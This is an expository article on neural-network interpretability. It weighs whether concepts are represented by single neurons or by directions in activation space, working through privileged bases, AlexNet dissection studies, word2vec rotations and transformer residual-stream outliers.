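# Concepts as single neurons or as directions in activation space

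## What it means to find a concept in a neuron or in a direction

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what these numbers represent. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they represent, including where an image classifier holds the information that a picture contains a dog. Researchers who locate this information can check whether the model uses it, monitor it while the model runs, or change it and see what happens.

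Researchers have mostly looked for concepts in single neurons or in directions. A single neuron, meaning one number in the list of activations, might be high when there is a dog and low when there isn't. A direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, might track whether there is a dog even though no single neuron does. Much of the early work on vision networks was on single neurons. Most of the field later moved to directions, and in 2025 and 2026 some researchers went back to neurons in large language models.

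### Reading a layer

A network computes in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and outputs one number, its activation. A layer's activations for one input form its activation vector. If the layer has 1,000 neurons, the vector is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one per neuron. These axes are called the neuron basis.

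Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose that for some input the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 4, so the activation vector is (3, 4). Anyone who looks for the concept in the first neuron reads the 3 and ignores the rest. Anyone who looks for it in a direction picks a weight for each neuron, say (0.6, 0.8), and adds up the weighted activations:

3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5

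This sum is the dot product of the two vectors. By convention, the squares of a direction's weights add up to 1 (here 0.36 + 0.64), so the reading is how far the activation vector extends along the direction. The vector (3, 4) points exactly along (0.6, 0.8), so the reading equals the vector's full length, 5.

Suppose another input gives (7, 1). The value along the direction is 4.2 + 0.8, which is 5 again, but the first neuron's activation has gone from 3 to 7. Someone watching only that neuron would think the concept had more than doubled in strength, which would be wrong if the concept lies along the direction. If it lies in the first neuron instead, someone watching only the direction would miss the change.

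Reading the first neuron is also a dot product, with the direction (1, 0). A neuron is a direction that puts all its weight on one axis, so every discovery of a concept in a neuron is also a discovery of a concept in a direction. People who look for directions therefore have no reason to deny that a concept can sit in one neuron. They can still disagree about whether the axes are special, that is, whether a concept is more likely to lie on an axis than along any of the infinitely many other directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation "basis aligned" if every concept's direction is a neuron's axis, and "partially basis aligned" if every concept's direction puts weight on only a few neurons.

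If concepts line up with individual neurons, a researcher can search for them by checking a finite list of neurons one by one. Otherwise, the researcher needs a method for choosing directions. In a space of word vectors, for example, one can subtract the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" and treat the difference as a gender direction. With this kind of method, the researcher has to guess in advance which concepts are represented.

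The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally represent concepts as directions. One reason to expect this is that the next layer can easily use a concept stored that way. Each neuron's weighted sum is a dot product, so it measures the previous layer's activations along some direction. A single neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a concept that lies along a direction, whereas a concept stored in a more complicated form would need several layers to recover. Elhage and colleagues, who give this argument, claim linearity only for the last step, in which the network has computed how strongly each concept is present and adds up the concepts' directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength. The earlier steps can be nonlinear, since "dog" is certainly not a linear function of the pixels.

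The word "concept" is also hard to define. Interpretability researchers usually say "feature", and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without fully committing to any. The first, any function of the input, would include "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture of two features. The second, a property that people understand, would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model discovered before any chemist did. The third, which they work with, is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also defines a concept in terms of neurons, those of a hypothetical larger network, even though the paper is one of the main ones on concepts as directions.

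### When the axes are special

Whether the axes are special depends on what the network does to the activations. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts with the simplest case, a network with no nonlinear functions. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, and the second multiplies the result by W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. If we rotate the activations between the layers by a rotation matrix O and build the reverse rotation O⁻¹ into the second layer's weights, the output becomes W₂O⁻¹OW₁x. The two rotations cancel, so the output is the same as before.

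Suppose the activations are (3, 4), as in the earlier example, and the next layer has weights (2, 1), so its output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. If we rotate the space so that the old direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes the first axis, the activations become (5, 0) and the next layer's weights become (2, −1). The output is still 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10, but the first neuron's activation is now 5 instead of 3. A direction that was spread over two neurons is now a single neuron, and the network behaves exactly as before. In a space like this, asking what the first neuron stands for makes little sense, because a different and equally good copy of the network would have a different first neuron. The same argument applies to any linear transformation whose inverse the next weights can apply.

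Most layers do contain a nonlinear function, and it usually acts elementwise, on each neuron's number separately. The simplest common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the weighted sums going into a ReLU layer are (−3, 4), the layer outputs (0, 4). If we first apply the same rotation, the sums become (1.4, 4.8). Neither is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (−3, 4) instead of (0, 4).

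No other choice of weights for the next layer can repair this for every input. A ReLU neuron's output is flat at zero on one side of a boundary and rises on the other, so it has a crease where the weighted sum of its inputs equals zero. The next layer's weights can only scale and add these outputs, so they can't put a crease where there wasn't one already. For a transformed layer with the same number of neurons to reproduce the original outputs, its creases have to be in the same places, so each new neuron has to take its sum from exactly one old neuron. That sum can be multiplied by a positive number, because the next layer's weights can undo the scaling, but a negative number would put the flat part on the wrong side. The only changes left are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive amounts, neither of which spreads a concept from one neuron over several.

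Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something about the architecture makes its axes different from other directions. They reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron stands for, but doesn't guarantee an answer. It makes concepts more likely to line up with the axes, but other pressures can counteract this, mainly superposition, the storing of more concepts than a layer has dimensions.

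The algebra is about exact equality, so it leaves open whether later layers could adapt to a rotated layer and do nearly as well. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's weighted sums, before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on up the network. Even after retraining, accuracy was substantially lower, and it fell more the deeper they went. Error rose about as much as when they replaced the same layers with random, untrained weights.

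So the axes matter to the computation, at least in that network. The experiment didn't test whether the neurons stand for anything a person would recognise, and it doesn't show that there is one correct set of axes. Brown and colleagues also compared pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights. They reordered the neurons to match as closely as possible, then measured how closely the matched neurons varied together. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match, and in all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched worse than two untrained ones. This is an average over all neurons, so some neurons, such as curve detectors, could still recur across networks, as Elhage and colleagues report from earlier work. But it is a reason not to assume that a neuron found in one network has a counterpart in another.

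It also matters that the rotation in this experiment came before the nonlinearity. After the nonlinearity, the activations go straight into the next layer's weights, which can read any direction as easily as an axis. A neuron's axis is special because of how the network computes the activation along it, but the next layer doesn't have to use each activation separately. Someone can therefore accept everything above about ReLU and still look for directions in a layer of neurons.

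### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, and a transformer contains both kinds of space. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so at any point the stream is the sum of what earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and contain the neurons.

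An MLP layer first takes a dot product between the residual stream and each neuron's input weights, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. That gives the neurons' activations. Each neuron also has an output vector, which training fixes and which is as long as the residual stream. The layer multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds them all to the residual stream. Leaving out some details, with x for the residual stream, rᵢ for the input weights of neuron i, oᵢ for its output vector and σ for the nonlinear function:

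aᵢ = σ(rᵢ · x)

x_new = x + a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + a₃o₃ + …

If a neuron's activation is 3 and its output vector begins (0.2, −0.1, …), the neuron adds (0.6, −0.3, …) to the stream. Doubling the activation doubles the length of the added vector without changing its direction.

An MLP neuron is both an axis and a direction. It is an axis in the space of its layer's hidden neurons, where the nonlinearity makes that axis special. It also reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another, and neither has to align with the stream's axes. The stream's axes have no elementwise nonlinearity, so Elhage and colleagues list the residual stream as an example of a space without a privileged basis and transformer MLPs as an example of one with it.

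It helps to check which space a claim about "neurons" refers to. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) searched for neurons that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it emergency-department records and used diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each pairing of a neuron with a code, they computed a selectivity score, which would be 1 if the neuron's measured association were with that code alone. Most neurons were not selective for any particular code. The highest score was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had not found a neuron that responds almost exclusively to one concept. However, they searched the 192 numbers that each of the model's 12 encoder layers passes on, not the hidden neurons inside an MLP layer. There is less reason to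 expect the axes of that space to be special, so the result is only modest evidence about MLP neurons.

### Where the two ideas came from

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a neuroscience joke, whose history Gross (2002) traces in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT about a fictional neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 brain cells that respond only to a person's mother, and destroys them in a patient. The patient still remembers the meals his mother cooked, but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a similar idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons. Horace Barlow's 1972 paper on a "neuron doctrine" for perception made the single cell a serious unit of explanation. But Gross recounts that Barlow thought one cell could not capture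 every aspect of something seen, and proposed that a small number of "cardinal" cells do it together. He chose the name in response to William James's single "pontifical" cell, since the church has many cardinals but one pope. Barlow's proposal is closer to a direction with weight on a few neurons than to a single axis.

Researchers who built artificial networks made the case for spreading each concept over many units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted a local representation, with one unit for each thing, with a distributed one, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. They thought the strength of distributed representation was its efficient use of the processing abilities of a network of simple units. They also said that it generalises automatically. If a network learns that chimpanzees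 like onions by adjusting the connections from its chimpanzee pattern, it also partly learns that gorillas do, because the gorilla pattern shares many of the same units. With one unit per animal, this effect requires an extra mechanism. Paul Smolensky's chapter in the same collection, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), treated descriptions in terms of units and in terms of concepts as two coordinate systems for the same space, with one coordinate for each unit or one for each concept's pattern. In a linear network the change of basis is exact, and the laws governing the concepts have the same form as the laws governing the units. Smolensky said that this equivalence fails when the units are nonlinear, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately but not on each concept separately. Two years later, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) called the activities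 of single units "subsymbols" and held that a large number of them typically correspond to what a person would name with one symbol.

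## AlexNet: testing single units against random and learned directions

The original AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. Over the next few years, researchers used AlexNet and similar networks to test whether single units match concepts better than other directions do. They got opposite answers at first, mainly because they measured the match in different ways.

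### Top images

The usual way to interpret a unit was to find the images that activate it most and see what they have in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this down as a maximisation. Let φ(x) be a layer's activation vector for an image x, let I be a set of images held out of training, and let eᵢ be the direction with all its weight on unit i. The unit's top image is then

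x′ = argmax φ(x) · eᵢ, over all x in I

Szegedy and colleagues then put a random direction v in place of eᵢ:

x′ = argmax φ(x) · v, over all x in I

Szegedy and colleagues collected the images with the highest values for single units and for random directions, first in a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then in AlexNet. On the digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for AlexNet also looked coherent for both units and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and they doubted that networks separate different properties of an image into different units.

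However, they judged the rows of images by eye and looked only at the top of each ranking. A unit whose top ten images all show dogs could still fail to respond to most dogs, or respond to many other things a little further down the ranking.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score over a whole dataset. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels are masks, which mark the pixels where the concept appears.

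AlexNet's early layers are convolutional, which means that each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. A unit therefore produces a grid of activations, its activation map, instead of a single number. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. They enlarged each map to the size of the image and kept only the region above the threshold. They then treated this region as the unit's guess at where its concept is, and compared it with the mask:

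overlap score = (pixels in both the region and the mask) ÷ (pixels in either)

The sums run over the whole dataset. If a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, the masks for "lamp" cover 15,000, and the two overlap in 5,000, the score is 5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, because regions and masks of equal total size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. But Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors without changing how the networks ranked. If a unit passed for several concepts, they kept the highest-scoring one. They then counted the different concepts a layer's units matched, so twenty lamp detectors would count as one.

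They also checked the automatic labels against human judgement. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written.

### Rotating conv5

Bau and colleagues could use this count to test the earlier conclusion. If concepts lie along most directions, rotating the space should change which concepts the axes match, but not how many. If training has lined concepts up with the units, rotation should lower the count.

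Network Dissection applied a random rotation Q to the 256-dimensional space, replacing each activation vector f(x) with Qf(x). Each "unit" of the rotated layer is a random direction in the original one. The paper also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers Q^α. At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 0.5 applying the rotation twice gives Q, and at α = 1 the rotation is complete. The number of matched concepts fell as α increased and was 80% lower after the full rotation.

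*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) is a longer account of the same project. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both networks, but it dropped more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

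The next layer's weights can undo such a rotation exactly, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed that training can compensate for it too. They froze the scene network's convolutional layers, rotated their output and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without a rotation. Accuracy fell much further in Brown and colleagues' retraining experiment, but they applied the rotation before the nonlinearity rather than after it.

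Rotating a layer leaves it about equally useful to the rest of the network, but its axes then match far fewer labelled concepts. This is strong evidence that AlexNet's units are more interpretable than random directions, at least for concepts that Broden covers.

Random directions are a weak baseline, so a lower count after a random rotation isn't evidence that a single unit is the best place to look for a concept. Suppose AlexNet spreads "dog" over five units. One of the five could easily pass the 0.04 cut-off alone, but a random rotation would mix it with 255 others and push it below. The count would fall even though no single unit was the best direction for "dog". Bau and colleagues expected some spreading like this, and cited earlier work in which concepts lined up with combinations of several units.

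### Why top examples mislead

An example from Zhou and colleagues helps explain their disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. In the rotated layer, the top images for the direction that best matched "head" looked very consistent, but the direction had a lower overlap score over the whole dataset than the best original unit.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied this problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. They computed the model's final-layer vector for each of 624,712 sentences from four datasets, then looked at the ten sentences with the highest value on a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In a set of novels, they described characters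 pulling objects out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one dataset could have confidently misdescribed the neuron.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%). The top sentences did have something in common, but the pattern usually changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

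Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mostly geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and the sentences furthest out along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space, so a different cluster is furthest out in each one. The top examples for a direction can therefore be coherent even if the direction doesn't stand for anything in general. If image networks also place similar images close together, which seems likely, this would account for what Szegedy and colleagues saw without implying that random directions are as meaningful as single units.

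The near tie between 80% and 82% is weaker evidence about neurons than it seems, because Bolukbasi and colleagues, like Knauer and Rodner, searched the vector that a whole layer passes on, not the hidden neurons of an MLP layer. Their objection to the method applies to any direction, including carefully chosen ones. They recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets.

### Learned combinations

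Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single units with learned combinations of units, which are a stronger alternative than random directions. They were sceptical of single units because a layer has far fewer units than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. Conv5 has 256 units, and Broden alone has 1,197 concepts. They used the Broden images and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to learn a separate combination of units for each concept.

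Their first task was to mark the pixels where a concept appears, for the 682 concepts with suitable masks. As the baseline, they picked the unit with the best overlap score on training images and scored it again on separate validation images. For the combination, they learned one weight wₖ for every unit k in the layer:

M(x; w) = σ(w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …)

Here bₖ is 1 where unit k's activation exceeds its 0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the predicted region if that value is above ½. Because this method reduces every activation to 0 or 1 before weighting it, the combination isn't quite a direction in activation space. For the second task, deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, they weighted each unit's average activation directly, so those combinations are directions in the usual sense.

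In the first task, the combination did at least as well as the best unit for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in conv5. In the second task, the figure was between 85% and just over 90% in all five layers. High percentages are to be expected, because a single unit is a combination with one nonzero weight, so a well-fitted combination can't do worse than the best unit on the images used to fit it. Poor fitting is the likely reason when it does worse on new images. In the second task, the conv5 combination did worse for 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 training images showing them.

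Fong and Vedaldi put the improvement over single units at two to four times for networks trained on labelled images, and five to six times for AlexNets trained without labels. Even the best single units were fairly poor detectors of these concepts. The best one for "dog", for example, had zero overlap with the dogs in many images, often because none of its activations there reached the threshold.

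They then measured how many units a concept needs by keeping only the units with the largest weights and retraining. In the pixel task on conv5, performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In the second task, it levelled off at around 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. These numbers are rough because training became less stable as they added units, but most are well below 256. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, many of these concepts look partially basis aligned.

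For 82% of concepts in conv5, the units that detected the concept better alone also tended to get larger positive weights in the combination. The learned directions therefore lean towards the same axes on which Bau and colleagues found their detectors. This fits well with the rotation test, since a random rotation would disrupt both the detectors and this alignment.

A single unit can also contribute to several concepts. Unit 66 in conv5 responds to the torsos of farm animals and is useful for "sheep", "horse" and "cow". Fong and Vedaldi found that some units were the best unit for 20 or more concepts, though some sharing was inevitable because there were more concepts than units. One could also describe unit 66 as a unit for a single concept that Broden doesn't list, "animal torso".

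An earlier, small test by Bau and colleagues bears on whether a shortage of units causes the spreading. When they tripled conv5 to 768 units, its units matched many more concepts, and accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of matched concepts further. They suggest that either AlexNet had reached its limit in separating concepts, or no more separate concepts would help it classify scenes.

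Treating concepts as directions also lets researchers compare them. Fong and Vedaldi measured the dot product between the unit-length weight vectors of different concepts, and the nearest concept to "dog" was "cat" at 0.81, followed by "horse" at 0.73. When they added the vectors for "grass" and "blue" and subtracted the one for "green", the nearest concept was "sky", though at only 0.17.

### Whether the network relies on selective units

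A unit can match a concept without mattering much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much performance suffered. They used three networks of different sizes, trained on MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet. For each unit they also computed how selective it was for one of the classes that the network had to tell apart:

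selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

Removing the more selective units did not consistently do more damage, which suggests that the networks did not depend mainly on them. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the MNIST network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage there. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing the others.

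Morcos and colleagues warn that interpreting networks through their most selective units may be misleading. This warning is fair for units that respond to one output class. But a unit that detected wheels or curved edges perfectly would still get a low selectivity score, because it would be active for many classes. They say they did not measure selectivity for such features, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the detectors in Network Dissection. Removing units one at a time can also hide a unit's importance if other units duplicate it.

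Both groups found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, makes units less selective. In Bau and colleagues' experiment, AlexNet was about as accurate with batch normalisation (50.5%) as without it (about 50.0%), but the units of the network trained with it matched far fewer concepts. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training. If so, how well units line up with concepts depends partly on a choice engineers make for other reasons.

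### Comparing the axes of different networks

All these tests depend on a list of concepts that people chose. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) avoids such lists by testing whether separately trained networks learn the same axes. If the axes were arbitrary, two networks might represent the same information, but a unit in one would have no particular counterpart in the other.

For two networks of equal size, one can pair each unit with a unit in the other network so that the average correlation between partners, over many images, is as high as possible. Khosla and Williams extended this to networks of different sizes by letting units share partners. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the responses of unit i in one network and unit j in the other, scaled so that their dot product is a correlation, the score is

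s = the maximum over P of the sum of Pᵢⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the strength of the match between the two units. The total matching strength is divided equally among the units in each network, so when a network of 3 units is matched to one of 6, each unit in the smaller network has twice the matching strength of a unit in the larger. Without equal shares, every unit could be matched to whichever unit it most resembled, and a very wide network would look similar to every other network.

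They then gradually rotated one network's axes, as Bau and colleagues had, and the score fell steadily. This happened in both early and late layers, whether the two networks differed only in their random starting weights or had different architectures or training images. The original axes therefore agree better across networks than rotated ones do.

Brown and colleagues found that trained networks often match each other worse than untrained ones do. That doesn't contradict this result, because their baseline was untrained networks, not rotated axes. Khosla and Williams also say that the axes are similar but not identical, and that most hidden units have no meaning people can recognise.

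Khosla and Williams used the same score to compare networks with brain scans of four people who had each viewed 1,000 images. Fitting a linear map from each network to the brain activity gave similar results for every network and brain region, but unit-by-unit matching showed differences. Networks trained to recognise objects matched the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition, better than they matched the two other visual pathways. Convolutional networks also matched the ventral stream better than transformers did. The brain units were voxels, small blocks of tissue with many cells each, so this is agreement between axes at a much coarser scale than single neurons.

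In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the work to several brain systems. They found that the axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes have advantages, such as requiring fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage.

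In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help with the task. They trained 180 image classifiers, some to match the axes of a reference network and some to avoid them. Those trained to match were more accurate for every layer tested, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. But the matching score also depends on what the layer as a whole represents, so networks trained to avoid the reference may have lost some useful information along with the axes. That would exaggerate the benefit of matching.

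*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason to expect some agreement between networks. Suppose the weighted sums of two ReLU networks are related by a linear map, plus a constant, at one layer and again at the next. The earlier argument about the creases in a ReLU layer then implies that each unit the task uses in the first network equals a unit in the second, up to scaling. If a layer has 100 units and the task can't be solved with fewer than 60 of them, at least 60% must have a counterpart. The guarantee is much weaker for networks with many spare units. Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't show that their units mean anything to a person.

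In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) argue that principal components, rather than neurons, are the natural basis for understanding what a network learns. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Chen and Bonner compared the two during the ImageNet training of ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier than AlexNet. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one pass through the training images, and those with less variance took progressively longer. The neurons showed no clear order of this kind. Chen and Bonner make a good case that principal components describe the order of learning better than neurons do. But variance alone determines which directions count as principal components, and a direction along which activations vary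 a lot could easily mix several concepts.

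## Word vectors and the residual stream: spaces whose axes could be rotated

AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes its axes special even before training. Word vectors have no such function, and they supplied the best-known early evidence that concepts can be directions. In 2013, researchers at Google introduced word2vec, which learns a vector for every word in a large collection of text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) gave what became the standard example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" produces a vector whose closest match is "queen".

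### Why word2vec's axes are arbitrary

The skip-gram version of word2vec learns by predicting which words appear near a given word. Each word has an input vector v, for when it is the given word, and an output vector u, for when it is the word to predict. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, define the probability of finding word c near word w as

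p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) ÷ (the sum of exp(u_k · v_w) over every word k in the vocabulary)

That sum is slow to compute for a vocabulary of 100,000 words or more. One of their faster alternatives is negative sampling, which trains the vectors to distinguish real neighbours from randomly drawn words. It too uses only dot products between input and output vectors.

Rotating both sets of vectors in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged. Here are some invented vectors, before and after the rotation that turns the direction (0.6, 0.8) into the first axis:

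| Word | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| man (input) | (4, 1) | (3.2, −2.6) |
| woman (input) | (4, 2) | (4, −2) |
| king (input) | (1, 4) | (3.8, 1.6) |
| queen (input) | (1, 5) | (4.6, 2.2) |
| throne (output) | (−1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |

The dot product of "throne" with "king" is −1 + 4 = 3 in the original version and 0.76 + 2.24 = 3 in the rotated one. Its dot product with "man" is −3 in both, so the two versions make the same predictions.

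In the original version, "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" are both (0, 1), so someone who looked at the axes would think they had found a gender neuron. In the rotated version, both differences are (0.8, 0.6), so gender is a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron. Both versions fit the text equally well. As *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) points out, any rotation of an optimal set of vectors is also optimal, and the set that training reaches depends on the starting vectors.

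The analogy works in both versions:

(1, 4) − (4, 1) + (4, 2) = (1, 5)

(3.8, 1.6) − (3.2, −2.6) + (4, −2) = (4.6, 2.2)

The formula for p(c | w) also helps explain why such differences are meaningful. The dot product of "throne" with "king" minus "man" is 3 − (−3) = 6. This dot product is high for words that are much more likely to appear near "king" than near "man", and low for words that are more likely to appear near "man". The difference between two word vectors therefore reflects how the words' usual contexts differ. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues explain addition in a similar way. Adding two vectors corresponds to multiplying their context probabilities, which favours contexts that are likely for both words. For example, "Russia" plus "river" is close to "Volga River".

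The training objective allows more than rotations. Stretching the input vectors along some direction and shrinking the output vectors along the same direction to compensate would leave every prediction the same. But as *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model with Rectification* (2018) shows, only rotations and reflections preserve the lengths of the word vectors and the dot products among them. So the objective doesn't fully determine the angles that analogies depend on, and a stretch could change which word is closest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman".

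### The excluded words

"Closest" here means with the highest cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues wrote 19,544 analogy questions and counted an answer as correct only if the closest word was exactly the expected one. With their 640-dimensional skip-gram vectors, 55% of the answers to questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar were correct. However, the researchers excluded the three words in each question from the possible answers.

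Suppose "queen" were at (2, 5) instead of at (1, 5), where the arithmetic lands. The arithmetic result would have a cosine of 0.983 with "queen" but 0.999 with "king", so the answer would be "king" unless the search excluded it.

Real word vectors usually behave like this. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that without the exclusion, the closest word was the starting word ("king" in this example) in 93% of cases and the word added to it ("woman") in another 5%. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, allowed the input words as answers on the same set of questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. They also tried "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", an analogy that people often use to show gender bias. The answer was "gynecologist" with the exclusion and "doctor" without it.

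The exclusion also means that a search can succeed with little help from the difference vector. Linzen got 70% of the plurals right by ignoring the difference and returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word, and still got 45% by moving in the opposite direction. Over all categories, though, the full arithmetic reached 60% in the same set of word vectors, 36 percentage points more than the nearest neighbour alone. The differences therefore do carry information about how words relate, but they are too short, or too inconsistent from pair to pair, for the famous equation to hold literally.

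### The same argument for the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues put word vectors and the transformer's residual stream in the same category, as spaces without a privileged basis. The stream does feed into MLP layers, which contain nonlinear functions, but a rotation can cancel out before it reaches them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the algebra. Let x be the stream, W_in the weights with which an MLP layer reads it, and W_out the weights with which it writes its result back. If we rotate the stream by Q, build the reverse rotation into W_in and apply Q to W_out, the layer adds

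QW_out σ(W_in Q⁻¹Qx) = QW_out σ(W_in x)

This is the original update, rotated in the same way as the stream. The neurons inside the layer have the same activations as before. Repeating this for every layer gives a model that behaves the same but has different axes in its stream.

Normalisation is a possible complication, because transformers rescale the stream before each layer uses it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average over all axes. Both methods usually then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. These last two steps depend on the choice of axes.

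### Outliers on particular axes

In practice the axes aren't interchangeable. Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This would be surprising if the orientation were arbitrary, because in a stream with 1,280 axes, a component along a random direction would typically put about 3% of its length on each axis.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 axes. They measured the problem with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the variance squared. The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to extreme values. A thousand values from a bell curve have a kurtosis of about 3, but replacing one of them with a value 20 standard deviations from the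 mean raises it to about 83.

If every concept had a random direction, the numbers in an activation vector would look like draws from a bell curve, so their kurtosis would be about 3. Elhage and colleagues found that the model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation. A high kurtosis suggests that the axes aren't arbitrary, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they are.

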